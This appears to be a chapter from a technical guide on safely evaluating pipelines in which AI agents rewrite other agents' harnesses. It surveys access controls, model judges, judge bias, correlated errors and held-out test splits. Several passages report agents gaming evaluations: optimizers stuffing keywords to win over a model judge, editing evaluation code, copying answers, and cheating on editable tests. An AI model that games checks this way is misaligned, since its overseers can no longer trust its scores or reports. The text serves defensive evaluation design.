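The evaluator should also have a separate permission that the author doesn't hold. Amazon's *L3M* system does this with *grants*, which are lists of what each agent may do. An agent can pass some of its permissions to agents it creates but can't add to its own. The software around the model checks the grant on every call, so a hostile instruction in a web page may change what the agent attempts but not what it is allowed to do. For experiments in which agents improve the system itself, *L3M* recommends putting the specification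 and evaluation criteria under a separate grant.

When a person approves a set of build instructions in *L3M*, the system also stores a fingerprint of the files, and any later edit cancels the approval. The refund shop could protect its checking program in the same way. But the proofs in *L3M* cover individual checks rather than the whole system, and they don't cover an agent with an unrestricted command shell. On 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, replacing the shell with only tools whose effects were reversible or limited in advance lowered the success rate within three attempts from 41.7% to 27.0%. A reasonable compromise is to let the author keep a shell on a machine that doesn't contain the evaluator or its data.

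The split into task sets should stay fixed. If the shop reshuffled its 1,000 tasks every week, tasks the author had already studied would end up in the validation set. Wahi splits each suite once, with the same share of passes and failures in both parts, and keeps that split for the whole run.

The author should receive only a total score from the held-out tasks. PROCTOR extracts the overall pass rate and withholds the failed cases from the models that diagnose failures and write patches. In the refund shop, the author might learn that a candidate passed 163 of the 200 validation tasks, but not which ones. Even a total reveals a little about the tasks, and this adds up when a pipeline reuses them. The evaluator should also erase the candidate's memory after each test. Otherwise, an agent that saves notes about past customers could carry validation tasks back to the author.

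Finally, the pipeline should log changes and file access, including refused attempts, somewhere the author can't edit. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models improve other agents, runs each optimizer inside a trusted harness that saves every change for audit. The harness also limits spending and keeps the agent's model fixed, so an optimizer can't raise the score by switching to a stronger model. A log can't replace the other safeguards, because it may miss some kinds of access and somebody has to read it.

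### When the pipeline can edit its own improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, hand-written procedure turned each failure log into an instruction for the next change. *Hyperagents* made this step editable as well. A *hyperagent* is a program that contains one agent for solving tasks and another for modifying the program, and it can rewrite either part.

In Zhang and colleagues' paper-acceptance experiment, the median test accuracy over five runs of each version was 71% when the part that modifies the agent could itself change, and 0% when it stayed fixed. This contrast overstates the benefit, because the starting agent failed to give answers in the required format, and learning the format was part of the improvement. But a pipeline that froze its whole improvement procedure for safety might still lose a lot of performance.

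Hyperagents can edit their prompts, tools, memory, logging, control code and how they read a model's output. They can't edit the evaluator, the task data, the underlying language model or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, they also can't edit the rule that chooses which variants become parents.

Zhang and colleagues tested an editable parent rule separately. Starting from random choice, the agents invented more sophisticated rules and reached an average test score of 0.49 across paper review and a robotics task. Random choice scored 0.43 and the hand-written rule 0.53, but none of the differences was statistically significant, so there is little evidence that letting agents edit the parent rule helps. Editing this rule is also less dangerous than editing the evaluator, because an agent that can edit the evaluator can change what counts as success. A bad parent rule can waste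 the budget or favour the descendants of the agent that wrote it, but every candidate still takes the same test.

The author should therefore be unable to edit anything that could change a candidate's score without changing how the candidate handles its tasks. By this standard, editable logging and scoring code that an agent writes for its own use are safe only if the evaluator keeps its own records. Wang and colleagues classed 59% of their findings in Hyperagents as changes to evaluation, although the official evaluator was outside the agents' reach. Some of these changes may have been to the agents' private measurements, and those would do less harm if the gate ignored the measurements.

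The gate and the setting that selects the official version should also stay out of the author's reach. Even then, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, hiding the test tasks prevents direct leakage but doesn't stop an agent from gaming the training score. It can do that without changing a protected file, by writing code that passes the visible tests but does little else.

After any approved correction to the checking program, the evaluator should rescore both the current version and the candidate. If the shop fixed a bug that had marked ten correct refunds as failures and rescored only the candidate, the candidate could appear ten tasks better without having improved.

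## When the evaluator is itself a language model

Locks stop an author from changing the evaluator, but they don't make it correct. The refund shop's checking program can compare a payment with the known right outcome, but it can't check whether the agent's message gave the customer the true reason for a refusal, because a good reply can be worded in too many ways. A person could check this, but would have to read 4,000 replies for a pipeline that tests 20 candidates on 200 validation tasks. The practical alternative is a *model judge*, a language model that scores another system's output.

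The judge reads the trace of a run, sometimes a reference answer, and a *rubric*, a written description of a good result. The shop's rubric might require the reply to name the amount refunded and the payment method, give the policy's actual reason for any refusal, and promise nothing beyond the policy. The judge then writes a verdict, which may be a pass or fail, a rating from 1 to 5, or a choice between two replies. Ordinary code extracts the verdict and adds it to the candidate's score. This step can go wrong too, as when Wahi's code filled in a 3 for every missing rating.

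Pipelines also use judges for jobs other than scoring, and models are much better at some of these jobs than at others. AgentDevel's blind critic labels failures, PROCTOR's Teacher grades the text of a patch before it runs, and some judges search an agent's work for signs of cheating.

### Cheap checks first

A judge should decide only what a program can't. In the refund shop, the checking program tests the payment first, and a wrong payment fails the task however good the reply was. The judge then reads the replies for the remaining tasks, about 160 of 200 for the current version. If the shop averaged the two scores instead, a candidate could make up for wrong refunds with good replies. The program can also take over parts of the rubric, such as checking whether the amount in the reply matches the amount in the payment record.

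The same order makes sense for reviewing a proposed change, partly because some checks take far more compute than others. Wahi measured token use (tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write) on one PROCTOR run with 100 contract cases. The models that diagnosed failures, wrote the patch and graded its text used about 15,000 tokens, while running the cases used about 45 million. Mechanical checks, such as counting the edits in a patch, take almost no compute by comparison. PROCTOR therefore applies these first, has the Teacher review the patch second, and runs the cases last, only on patches that have passed the earlier checks.

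### What an optimizer does to a judge

Wahi's catalogue of evaluation failures includes several errors of judgement. One judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, although it leaked memory and would eventually crash. A human expert gave it 1. Another program had hardcoded passwords and silently discarded every error, yet the judge praised its error handling as defensive. This judge had identified the relevant code but misinterpreted it, so telling it to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

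Judges can also be too strict. An agent reviewing a contract correctly flagged a forbidden 36-month term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon. In another case, an agent soundly explained why a clause was invalid, but the judge rejected the explanation because it lacked an expected phrase.

In a pipeline, unlike a one-off evaluation, errors like these affect which changes are kept as well as the scores, because the optimizer keeps whatever scores well. One of Wahi's optimizers found that the judge favored certain keywords, so it instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. A held-out set offers little protection against this, because the same judge scores the held-out tasks and favors the same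 keywords.

Wrong reference answers do similar damage. A data-loading bug had labelled some faulty contracts as compliant, including one that lacked required tax clauses. The agent flagged the missing clauses, the judge followed the label and marked the agent wrong, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. A human reviewer's written comments could still describe a mislabelled contract as faulty, so a simple comparison of comments and labels might have revealed the bug.

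Wahi tried to correct the judge's leniency by rewriting its instructions. Over four rounds of stricter definitions, score limits for known defects and required verification steps, the judge's exact agreement with reference scores on 54 codebases never rose above the original 46.3%. Wahi then had the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after, with no change to the rubric, and agreement reached 51.9%. A plausible explanation is that a model writes its answer in order, so reasons that come after a score can't affect the score and may only justify it.

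The evidence for this fix is thin, though. The 51.9% score is 28 of 54 codebases, compared with 25 under the original instructions, and each figure comes from a single run. Another model also supplied the reference scores for 39 of the codebases. Putting reasons first takes almost no extra effort, so it is still worth doing.

A team that tunes its judge also needs held-out examples to test the judge. Wahi's judge reached 80% agreement on the 15 codebases used to tune it. If those 15 were among the 54 codebases, the judge reached only about 41% agreement on the other 39 with the same instructions.

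### Mechanical checks and a separate gate agent

PROCTOR applies four mechanical checks to each patch before the Teacher reads it:

- a limit on the number of worked examples the patch adds to the prompt;
- a limit on the number of instructions it edits;
- a search for wording that tells the agent to read files or run commands;
- a trial application, which confirms that the prompt still loads and still asks for the same output format.

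The format check is there because a patch changed the requested output from a single record to a list, and the scoring code crashed on correct answers. Examples are limited because an example can overfit just by copying a training case.

Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals in about 50 rounds, but this total overstates how useful the mechanical checks were. Six were patches that the Teacher approved but that lowered the pass rate when PROCTOR ran the cases, in one instance from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two broke the limit on examples, apparently because the written guidance allowed three examples and the check allowed one. Two more were the gutted rubric and the agent that copied its answers, and a person caught the gutted rubric. The other three were patches that told the agent to read files or run commands. Three is a small number, but the checks take almost no resources to run.

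*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes Huawei's system for improving agents, which puts similar checks in a *gate agent* isolated from the agent that writes the changes. Before the pipeline tests a candidate, the gate agent inspects every edited file for leaked answers and bloated prompts. To detect leaked answers, a model judge compares the edits with failed training tasks and gives a score from 0 to 1, and the gate rejects anything above 0.8. To detect bloated prompts, the gate counts new worked examples and rejects more than five in a file. A rejected candidate goes back to the agent that wrote it with a written reason, and the pipeline drops it if three revisions don't fix the problem. In the refund shop, the leak check should catch the prompt line about $60 orders with a $20 gift card, because it repeats a logged request and its answer.

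Jiang and colleagues tested these checks on questions about telephone-network data. The full system answered 86.9% correctly, compared with 80.1% without the two checks. This suggests that the author takes shortcuts when the checks are absent, and that the shortcuts reduce accuracy on new questions. But the experiment covered only one dataset and one model, and it removed both checks together, so the whole benefit could have come from counting examples, which doesn't require a judge.

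Sending back reasons is also risky because an author with three revisions may learn to reword a leaked answer until it scores 0.79, much as PROCTOR's Optimizer may learn to get the Teacher's approval. An ordinary program is safer for detecting plain copying because rewording the reason for a change doesn't affect its result. PROCTOR's Teacher looks for stretches of about ten words that match a training case, which a short script could do more reliably.

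The judge is still useful for detecting copying that a word search would miss. It can also help decide whether a specific number belongs in the prompt. Wahi's test is whether the rule would still be correct if every test case were replaced. A rule that sends refunds above $500 to a manager passes if the shop's policy sets that limit, but it is overfitting if the prompt's author inferred $500 from three failed tasks. The judge can distinguish these cases only if it has access to the policy.

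### Do judges favour their own work?

A language model used as a judge may give higher scores to text that resembles its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) gave early evidence of this *self-preference*. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles, and the models tended to score their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognize their own writing, the models that got better at recognizing it also favoured it more.

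A model that prefers its own answer may be right, since a strong model's answer may really be better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated justified from unjustified preference by using tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Models that were better at solving the problems were generally better judges, and much of their preference for their own answers was justified. However, when a strong model's own answer was wrong, the model was especially likely to prefer it anyway. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this problem.

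This is a problem for a pipeline that uses the same model as both author and judge, because the judge matters most when the author is wrong. Judging in a fresh conversation helps, as Khullar and colleagues found, but it doesn't remove a preference that comes from the model itself.

Using a different model as the judge also helps, though a judge can be biased toward other models' work as well as its own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. The refund shop should therefore consider which errors a model makes, as well as which company built it, when choosing a judge.

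### Two judges that make the same mistake

Adding a second judge seems an obvious remedy. Suppose that each of two judges misses 10% of bad candidates and that the gate promotes a candidate only if both approve. If their errors are independent, both miss the same bad candidate 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they always miss the same ones, the figure stays at 10% and the second judge adds nothing. In general, for two judges with the same miss rate $p$,

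$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors on bad candidates. With $p = 0.1$ and a correlation of 0.5, both judges miss 5.5% of bad candidates, more than five times the figure for independent errors.

Engineers of critical software once hoped to benefit from independence in a similar way. Several teams would write the same program separately, and the computer would run all the versions and take a majority vote. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran each program on a million random inputs.

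The programs were good individually, and 23 of them were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together, compared with the roughly 126 such inputs expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The students worked alone and did not copy from each other, but they went wrong in the same places because some inputs were harder than others.

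Language models have more in common than those students did, because they learn from overlapping text and often from each other's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did larger and more accurate models from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that errors became more alike as models improved. Replacing both judges with stronger models may therefore lower the miss rate but make the second judge less useful.

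The shop can measure how often the two judges miss the same faults. It could write 100 candidates with known faults, such as one that refunds gift-card money to a bank card, and show them to both judges. If each judge misses 10 and only one miss is shared, the second judge has caught nine of the first judge's ten misses, but if six are shared, it has caught only four.

### Detecting cheating and judging plans

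Model judges can read every trace without fatigue. When Wahi reran unchanged suites, the result usually changed by at most one case. That consistency makes it easier to compare two candidates, although a consistent judge can still be too lenient.

Judges also do well at recognizing some kinds of cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. A judge read each problem and the final program and labelled the program as honest, cheating, or a shortcut that works only for some inputs. On clearly specified problems, GPT-5 caught every known case of cheating by two of the agents and raised one false alarm in 290 submissions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors. Hidden tests added little to what the judges found.

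This is encouraging, but those 290 submissions contained only four known cases of cheating. Gabor and colleagues reviewed flagged submissions by hand and spot-checked the rest, so they may have missed cheating that no method flagged. The judges also did worse on nine problems with faulty or overly narrow tests. In 18 submissions to these problems, GPT-5 missed two cases of cheating and raised two false alarms. It hadn't seen the tests, so it could mistake a wrong answer written to match a wrong test for an honest error.

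Longer tasks are probably harder to judge. Gabor and colleagues compare their results with those of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR found cheating in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs on more complex work, with a false alarm rate of 4.6% and a miss rate of 16.7%. At those rates, a judge reading all 789 runs would flag about 50, of which only 15 would involve cheating. A person could still check those 50 in far less time than it would take to read all 789.

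Judging whether a *plan* is good is a different skill, and models seem to be much worse at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs, plus or minus about 10 points. Guessing would give 50%, and another researcher would agree on an estimated 77%.

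A model that is strong at other work may still be a poor evaluator. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on a benchmark of 92 pairs, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. The benchmark is too small to reliably rank one model against another.

The comparison with human researchers is not entirely fair to the models, because the researchers discussed the proposals and each model judged alone. The task was also difficult for people, whose estimated agreement was only 53% before Baig and colleagues added the discussion and kept only the confident judgements. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models may have given too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

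Choosing between research proposals is harder than choosing between two versions of a refund prompt, but PROCTOR's Teacher approved six patches that then lowered the pass rate, which suggests the same weakness. A judge reading a patch has to predict its effects instead of observing them in a trace. The refund shop should let a judge reject a patch for an obvious fault, such as a copied answer, but promote a candidate only on the results of running it.

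### Auditing a sample

The judge's verdicts on those results need checking too. A lenient judge's errors are among the replies it passed, so reading only the failures and suspicious cases would miss them. The shop could have a person grade 40 randomly chosen passes without seeing the judge's reasons.

If the person rejects 4 of the 40, the best estimate is that 10% of the judge's passes are wrong, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%. An audit of this size is too small to separate two close candidates, but it can reveal a large problem, such as an author that has learned to use phrases the judge tends to pass. The judge's pass rate would then climb from one release to the next, while the person would reject a growing share of the replies it passed.

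## Whether improvements carry over to unseen tasks

Even an evaluator that makes no mistakes can only score the tasks it receives. The refund shop wants to know how a candidate will handle next month's requests. The shop can learn this from its held-out sets only if the tasks in them are about as unfamiliar to the candidate's author as next month's requests will be, which depends on how the shop splits its tasks.

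### How to split the tasks

The shop shuffled its 1,000 logged requests before dividing them. Suppose 50 of them were about kettles from one faulty batch, and the current agent wrongly refused all 50 because it mistook the leaks for ordinary wear. A shuffle puts about 30 of these requests in the development set and 10 in each held-out set. The author reads the 30 failures and adds an instruction to the prompt to refund anyone with a leaking kettle. The candidate then passes 170 of the 200 validation tasks instead of 160, and the sealed test set shows the same 5-point gain. But the shop has already sold the last of the batch, so the instruction will help almost no future customers.

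The split leaked because it put near-copies of the same request on both sides. This happens even with small groups. If a validation task has one near-duplicate elsewhere in the log, there is a 60% chance that the duplicate is in the development set. In a group of $k$ near-duplicates, the chance that the author has seen at least one of the others is about

$$1-0.4^{\,k-1},$$

which is already 97% for a group of five.

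To prevent this, the shop should group related requests before splitting and assign each whole group to one set. Requests belong together if they concern the same order, come from the same customer or describe the same product fault. A program can search for similar wording, and a person can decide the doubtful cases. Wrongly joining two requests does little harm, so the shop should join them when in doubt. If the shop also balances passes and failures across the sets, each set can keep its 80% pass rate. If all 50 kettle requests were in the development set, the new line would not change the validation score of 160.

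The right grouping depends on what will be new when people use the agent. A coding agent meant for unfamiliar projects needs a split by code repository. Otherwise, the author can learn how to run the tests for Django, a Python web framework, from one Django bug, and adding a note about this to the prompt will help with every other Django bug. If the agent will only ever work on Django, the note is a real improvement and a split by task is enough. Similarly, a company that sells one support agent to many businesses should keep each business's tasks on one side of the split.

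For the refund shop, a split by date is probably the most realistic, because a released version always handles requests that arrived after the ones its author studied, often about new products or under new policies. The oldest 600 requests would form the development set, the next 200 the validation set and the latest 200 the sealed test set. This split would also keep most of the kettle requests together without anyone having to identify them. However, the latest 200 requests may be unusual, for example because they all arrived just after Christmas. The shop should therefore run the current version and the candidate on the same requests, so that an unusually hard month affects both.

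A held-out set can also be too different from the development set. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the development benchmarks, but in a different domain or in fresh scenarios. A model may lie because someone pressures it or because someone instructs it to, and a fix for one mechanism may do nothing for the other. By the same reasoning, the shop should test its gift-card tool on gift-card orders with other products and amounts, because a set with no gift-card orders could show only whether the tool does harm, not whether it works.

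### Self-Harness: gains on hidden tasks that decided promotion

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had models improve their own harnesses and tested every change on tasks hidden from the author. In each round, the model attempts a set of visible tasks, and the pipeline groups the failures that share a cause. The same model then reads these groups and proposes several small changes, each aimed at one kind of failure. The pipeline tests each change separately on the visible tasks and on the hidden ones. If $\Delta_{\text{vis}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{hid}}$ are the changes in the number of passes on the two sets, it accepts a candidate only if

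$$\Delta_{\text{vis}} \ge 0,\qquad \Delta_{\text{hid}} \ge 0,\qquad \max(\Delta_{\text{vis}},\Delta_{\text{hid}}) > 0.$$

The pipeline accepts a change only if neither the development score nor the validation score falls and at least one rises. The refund shop would therefore reject a candidate that went from 480 to 490 development tasks passed but from 160 to 159 validation tasks passed. When several changes pass in one round, the pipeline merges them. The published algorithm adopts the merged harness without first applying the rule to it, so it could end up with changes that help separately but interfere with each other.

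The experiment covered three models and three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld, in which agents carry out tasks across several simulated apps. Pass rates rose on both sets of tasks in all nine combinations:

| Benchmark | Model | Visible tasks | Hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
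| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.5% → 58.2% | 34.8% → 40.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.1% → 42.5% | 18.2% → 39.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | GLM-5 | 53.7% → 58.2% | 48.5% → 50.0% |
| AppWorld | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.7% → 62.8% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| AppWorld | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.0% → 60.0% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| AppWorld | GLM-5 | 47.8% → 92.2% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

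Zhang and colleagues correctly call the hidden tasks held-out, but these tasks are a validation set rather than a sealed test set because their scores decide which changes are kept. The rule rejects any change that lowers the hidden score and accepts changes that pass an extra task or two by luck. The nine gains out of nine are therefore weaker evidence that improvements carry over to unseen tasks than they appear.

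Some of the sets were also small. The hidden Terminal-Bench percentages are all multiples of 1/42, which implies 21 tasks with two attempts each. MiniMax's 21-point gain is a rise from 17 passes to 26. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5 gained one pass in 66 attempts.

Luck can't explain the largest gains, though. On AppWorld's 90 hidden tasks, GLM-5 went from passing 74 of 180 attempts to passing 140 of 180. The exact size of that gain is uncertain without a sealed test, but at least some of it is very likely real.

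### A flat result on 34 unseen tasks

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, into 45 for training, 10 for validation and 34 for testing. They ran a method called Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) on the training tasks, chose the harness with the best validation score, and scored it on the test tasks. They switched off a part of AHE that fetches outside harnesses already tuned for the benchmark.

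The average test score was 63.2% both before and after. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 63.3% to 64.5%, GPT-5.4 stayed at 72.1%, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 54.4% to 53.0%. With two attempts at each of 34 tasks, each change is a difference of about one successful attempt.

AHE improved results only slightly on the tasks used to develop it. When Wang and colleagues used all 89 tasks for both development and scoring, the average success rate of a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. Their results therefore don't quite support their conclusion that AHE overfits severely, because there was little improvement that could fail to carry over to new tasks.

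The test was also too small to rule out a modest improvement. If all 68 attempts were independent, the difference between two harnesses would have a standard error of about 8 points for each model and 5 points for the average of the three. The true standard error is probably somewhat smaller because both harnesses attempted the same tasks, but a real gain of 5 points could still easily have gone undetected. The choice of harness was even less reliable, since a single task in the 10-task validation set changes the score by 10 points. The search lasted only five rounds, so the result provides little evidence about longer searches.

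The same paper also examines whether a developer would do better to use the computing budget for repeated attempts. It compares four ways of using five attempts per task, again on all 89 tasks, in two settings. The agent had no way to test its answers in the first setting. In the second, it could use the benchmark's own tests, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Method | No tests available | Tests available |
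|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Evolving one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Evolving a separate harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Evolving a shared harness came last among the four approaches in both settings. This makes repeated sampling a useful baseline, because a pipeline that tries many harnesses on the same tasks also gets many chances to solve them. A study without this baseline may credit the harness with gains that came from repeated attempts.

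Repeated sampling may not be the better choice in practice. The scores in the last column require the benchmark's tests, which a refund agent doesn't have when a real customer writes. Repeated sampling also multiplies the running cost of every future task by five, whereas a better harness needs only one search. An agent can't pay a refund five times and keep the best result, so the shop would have to run every attempt in a copy of its payment system.

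Wang and colleagues found much better results in long games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. When agents could rewrite their memory, tools and other parts of the harness during play, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5, compared with 43.3 for a fixed harness with the same budget of 2,000 actions. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The gains were smaller on five strategy and adventure games from the EdgeBench benchmark, from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. These experiments show that changing a harness can help a great deal, but they scored agents on the same games the agents had adapted to, so they don't test whether the changes would help with a new game.

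### Larger tests and sealed tests

The strongest positive evidence comes from *HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.8 improves the harness of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B. The system stores the best harness for each combination of the part changed and the kind of failure addressed, and later candidates can combine several stored harnesses. It makes every decision using only the training tasks, including checks that a gain is more than noise. At the end, it selects the harness with the best training score and evaluates it once on a sealed test set, with three attempts per task.

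| Benchmark | Gain on training tasks | Sealed test score | Gain on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 6.3 points | 36.1% → 45.4% | 9.3 points |
| LiveCode (programming) | 21.0 | 58.1% → 71.8% | 13.7 |
| Omni-MATH (mathematics) | 12.7 | 54.3% → 66.0% | 11.7 |
| BrowseComp+ (web research) | 16.1 | 16.9% → 30.8% | 13.9 |
| GDPval (office work) | 8.4 | 43.7% → 52.9% | 9.2 |
| AppWorld | 17.8 | 41.3% → 56.7% | 15.4 |
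| SWE-bench | 13.9 | 47.4% → 52.6% | 5.1 |

The first six gains were statistically significant, though the weakest (p = 0.033) would not be after a strict correction for seven tests. The AppWorld gain, measured on 168 tasks, was far too large to be chance. The SWE-bench gain was not significant, but a significant result was very unlikely with only 26 test tasks.

Most of these gains seem to have carried over because the main problem came from the model's behavior rather than from particular tasks. Qwen often used its whole budget on reasoning and returned nothing. The new harness detects this and retries with extended reasoning switched off, which helps as much with a mathematics problem as with a web search.

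Luo and colleagues also report that HarnessBank outperformed the Darwin Gödel Machine and GEPA, a method for improving prompts. That comparison is less convincing because those two methods had to use the small Qwen model to write their changes.

*Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of unseen tasks. It chose 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified at random for development and kept the other 450 for evaluation. The HarnessCompass system forbids changes that mention a particular task, test or piece of project code. Whoever writes a change has to ask whether it would help with an unfamiliar software library, and discard it if it wouldn't. With GPT-5.4, the score on the 450 tasks rose from 51.6% to 60.4%.

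They also ran AHE, which had shown no gain on Wang and colleagues' 34 test tasks. This time it ran for 20 rounds and gained 9 points on the 50 development tasks but only 3.1 on the 450 unseen ones, so about a third of its improvement carried over. HarnessCompass gained 12 points on the development tasks and 8.8 on the unseen ones, so almost three quarters of its improvement carried over. A true gain of 3 points for AHE would also be consistent with the lack of a measured gain on the 34 tasks.

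In an ablation, two versions of HarnessCompass both scored 66% on the 50 development tasks, but they scored 55.8% and 60.4% on the unseen tasks. Both versions added the agent's own complaints about its harness to the evidence the author received. The higher-scoring version also developed code and written guidance separately before merging them. The development score alone could not have identified which version would do better on the unseen tasks.

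The 450 held-out tasks were new, but most of their projects had probably already appeared in the other 50. SWE-bench Verified draws on only 12 repositories, and 231 of its 500 tasks come from Django. A random sample of 50 would contain about 23 Django tasks, leaving more than 200 among the other 450. The result is good evidence that the changes help with new bugs in familiar projects, but weaker evidence that they help in unfamiliar ones.

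Wahi reports a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. PROCTOR used 81 of 100 contract-editing cases for training and held out 19. One optimization run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out cases. The held-out gain is just two cases, and the held-out score can move only in steps of 5.3 points, so the closeness of the two figures means little, although Wahi considers it unlikely to be coincidence. The gain is encouraging because it is larger than the usual change between Wahi's reruns, but it is not strong evidence.

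### Training on several benchmarks at once

An agent may also have to handle new kinds of work. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, tested this by developing each harness on five benchmarks together, covering command-line work, simulated phone apps, financial documents, banking support and software repair. Each of four models started with a bare 49-line harness and rewrote it over five rounds. Every round used 60 new tasks, 12 from each benchmark, so no model saw a task twice. Xu then scored the final harnesses on unseen tasks from the same benchmarks.

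GLM-5.3 gained 5.3 points on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 9.1) and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5.0 (1.5 to 8.6). Xu ran the GPT-5.6 Sol experiment three times, and the final averages differed by less than a point. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, but its confidence interval includes zero. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2 points (4.8 to 13.8).

Xu's pipeline had no validation set and accepted any new version that ran, whether or not it scored better. In the first round, Luna added code that deleted old parts of a long conversation, and this sometimes removed the user's request. The agent then kept searching for information it had already received until it ran out of time. Luna misdiagnosed this as pointless repetition and, over the next three rounds, cut the conversation history the harness kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. By the end, 31% of runs timed out, up from 6%. Comparing each new version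 with the starting harness on a few dozen held-out tasks would probably have stopped this early.

Xu also tested GPT-5.6 Sol's harness on five benchmarks not used in its development. The average score rose from 58.5 to 70.9, but most of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 34 to 90. The starting harness passed the full output of every search to the model and crashed when the output was too long, whereas the new harness shortened it. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was only 1.6 points and could have been chance. The higher overall average therefore doesn't show that the harness helps on new benchmarks generally, although it did no apparent harm on these four.

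### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied a related question about a model's weights. In their study, copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would make small open models less prone to ten failures, such as deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. The copies read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and received its scores, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours. For each failure, they tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, knowing the benchmarks' names but never seeing the test examples.

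The study tested the methods on a separate benchmark for each failure, which was kept hidden from the automated researchers. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this benchmark in all ten cases. Chen and colleagues then used the benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which they acknowledge makes it a validation set for any later test. Their final test used Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and questions another over several turns. The chosen methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

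This is better evidence than the headline comparison with people, in which Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the model's deception score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The automated researchers had been optimizing that score, and each of their results was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results.

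The hidden benchmarks could also miss some harms. The study rejected methods that significantly damaged general ability, but its test of instruction-following had only 200 prompts and could miss a drop of 10 points. Scores on this test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but no drop was large enough to trigger a rejection. The refund shop could make the same mistake if it tested a new refund tool on many refunds but only a few complaints.

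### Why the results differ

Small test sets explain part of the disagreement, but the studies also gave their pipelines different problems to solve. Most of the successful pipelines started from a very simple harness with obvious room for improvement. Xu's starting harness had no time limit on commands and no way to shorten a long conversation. The three models that improved ended up about level with Claude Code and Codex, the professionally built harnesses for the same models, and the remaining differences were too small to distinguish from chance. A pipeline that starts from a mature harness may improve it much less.

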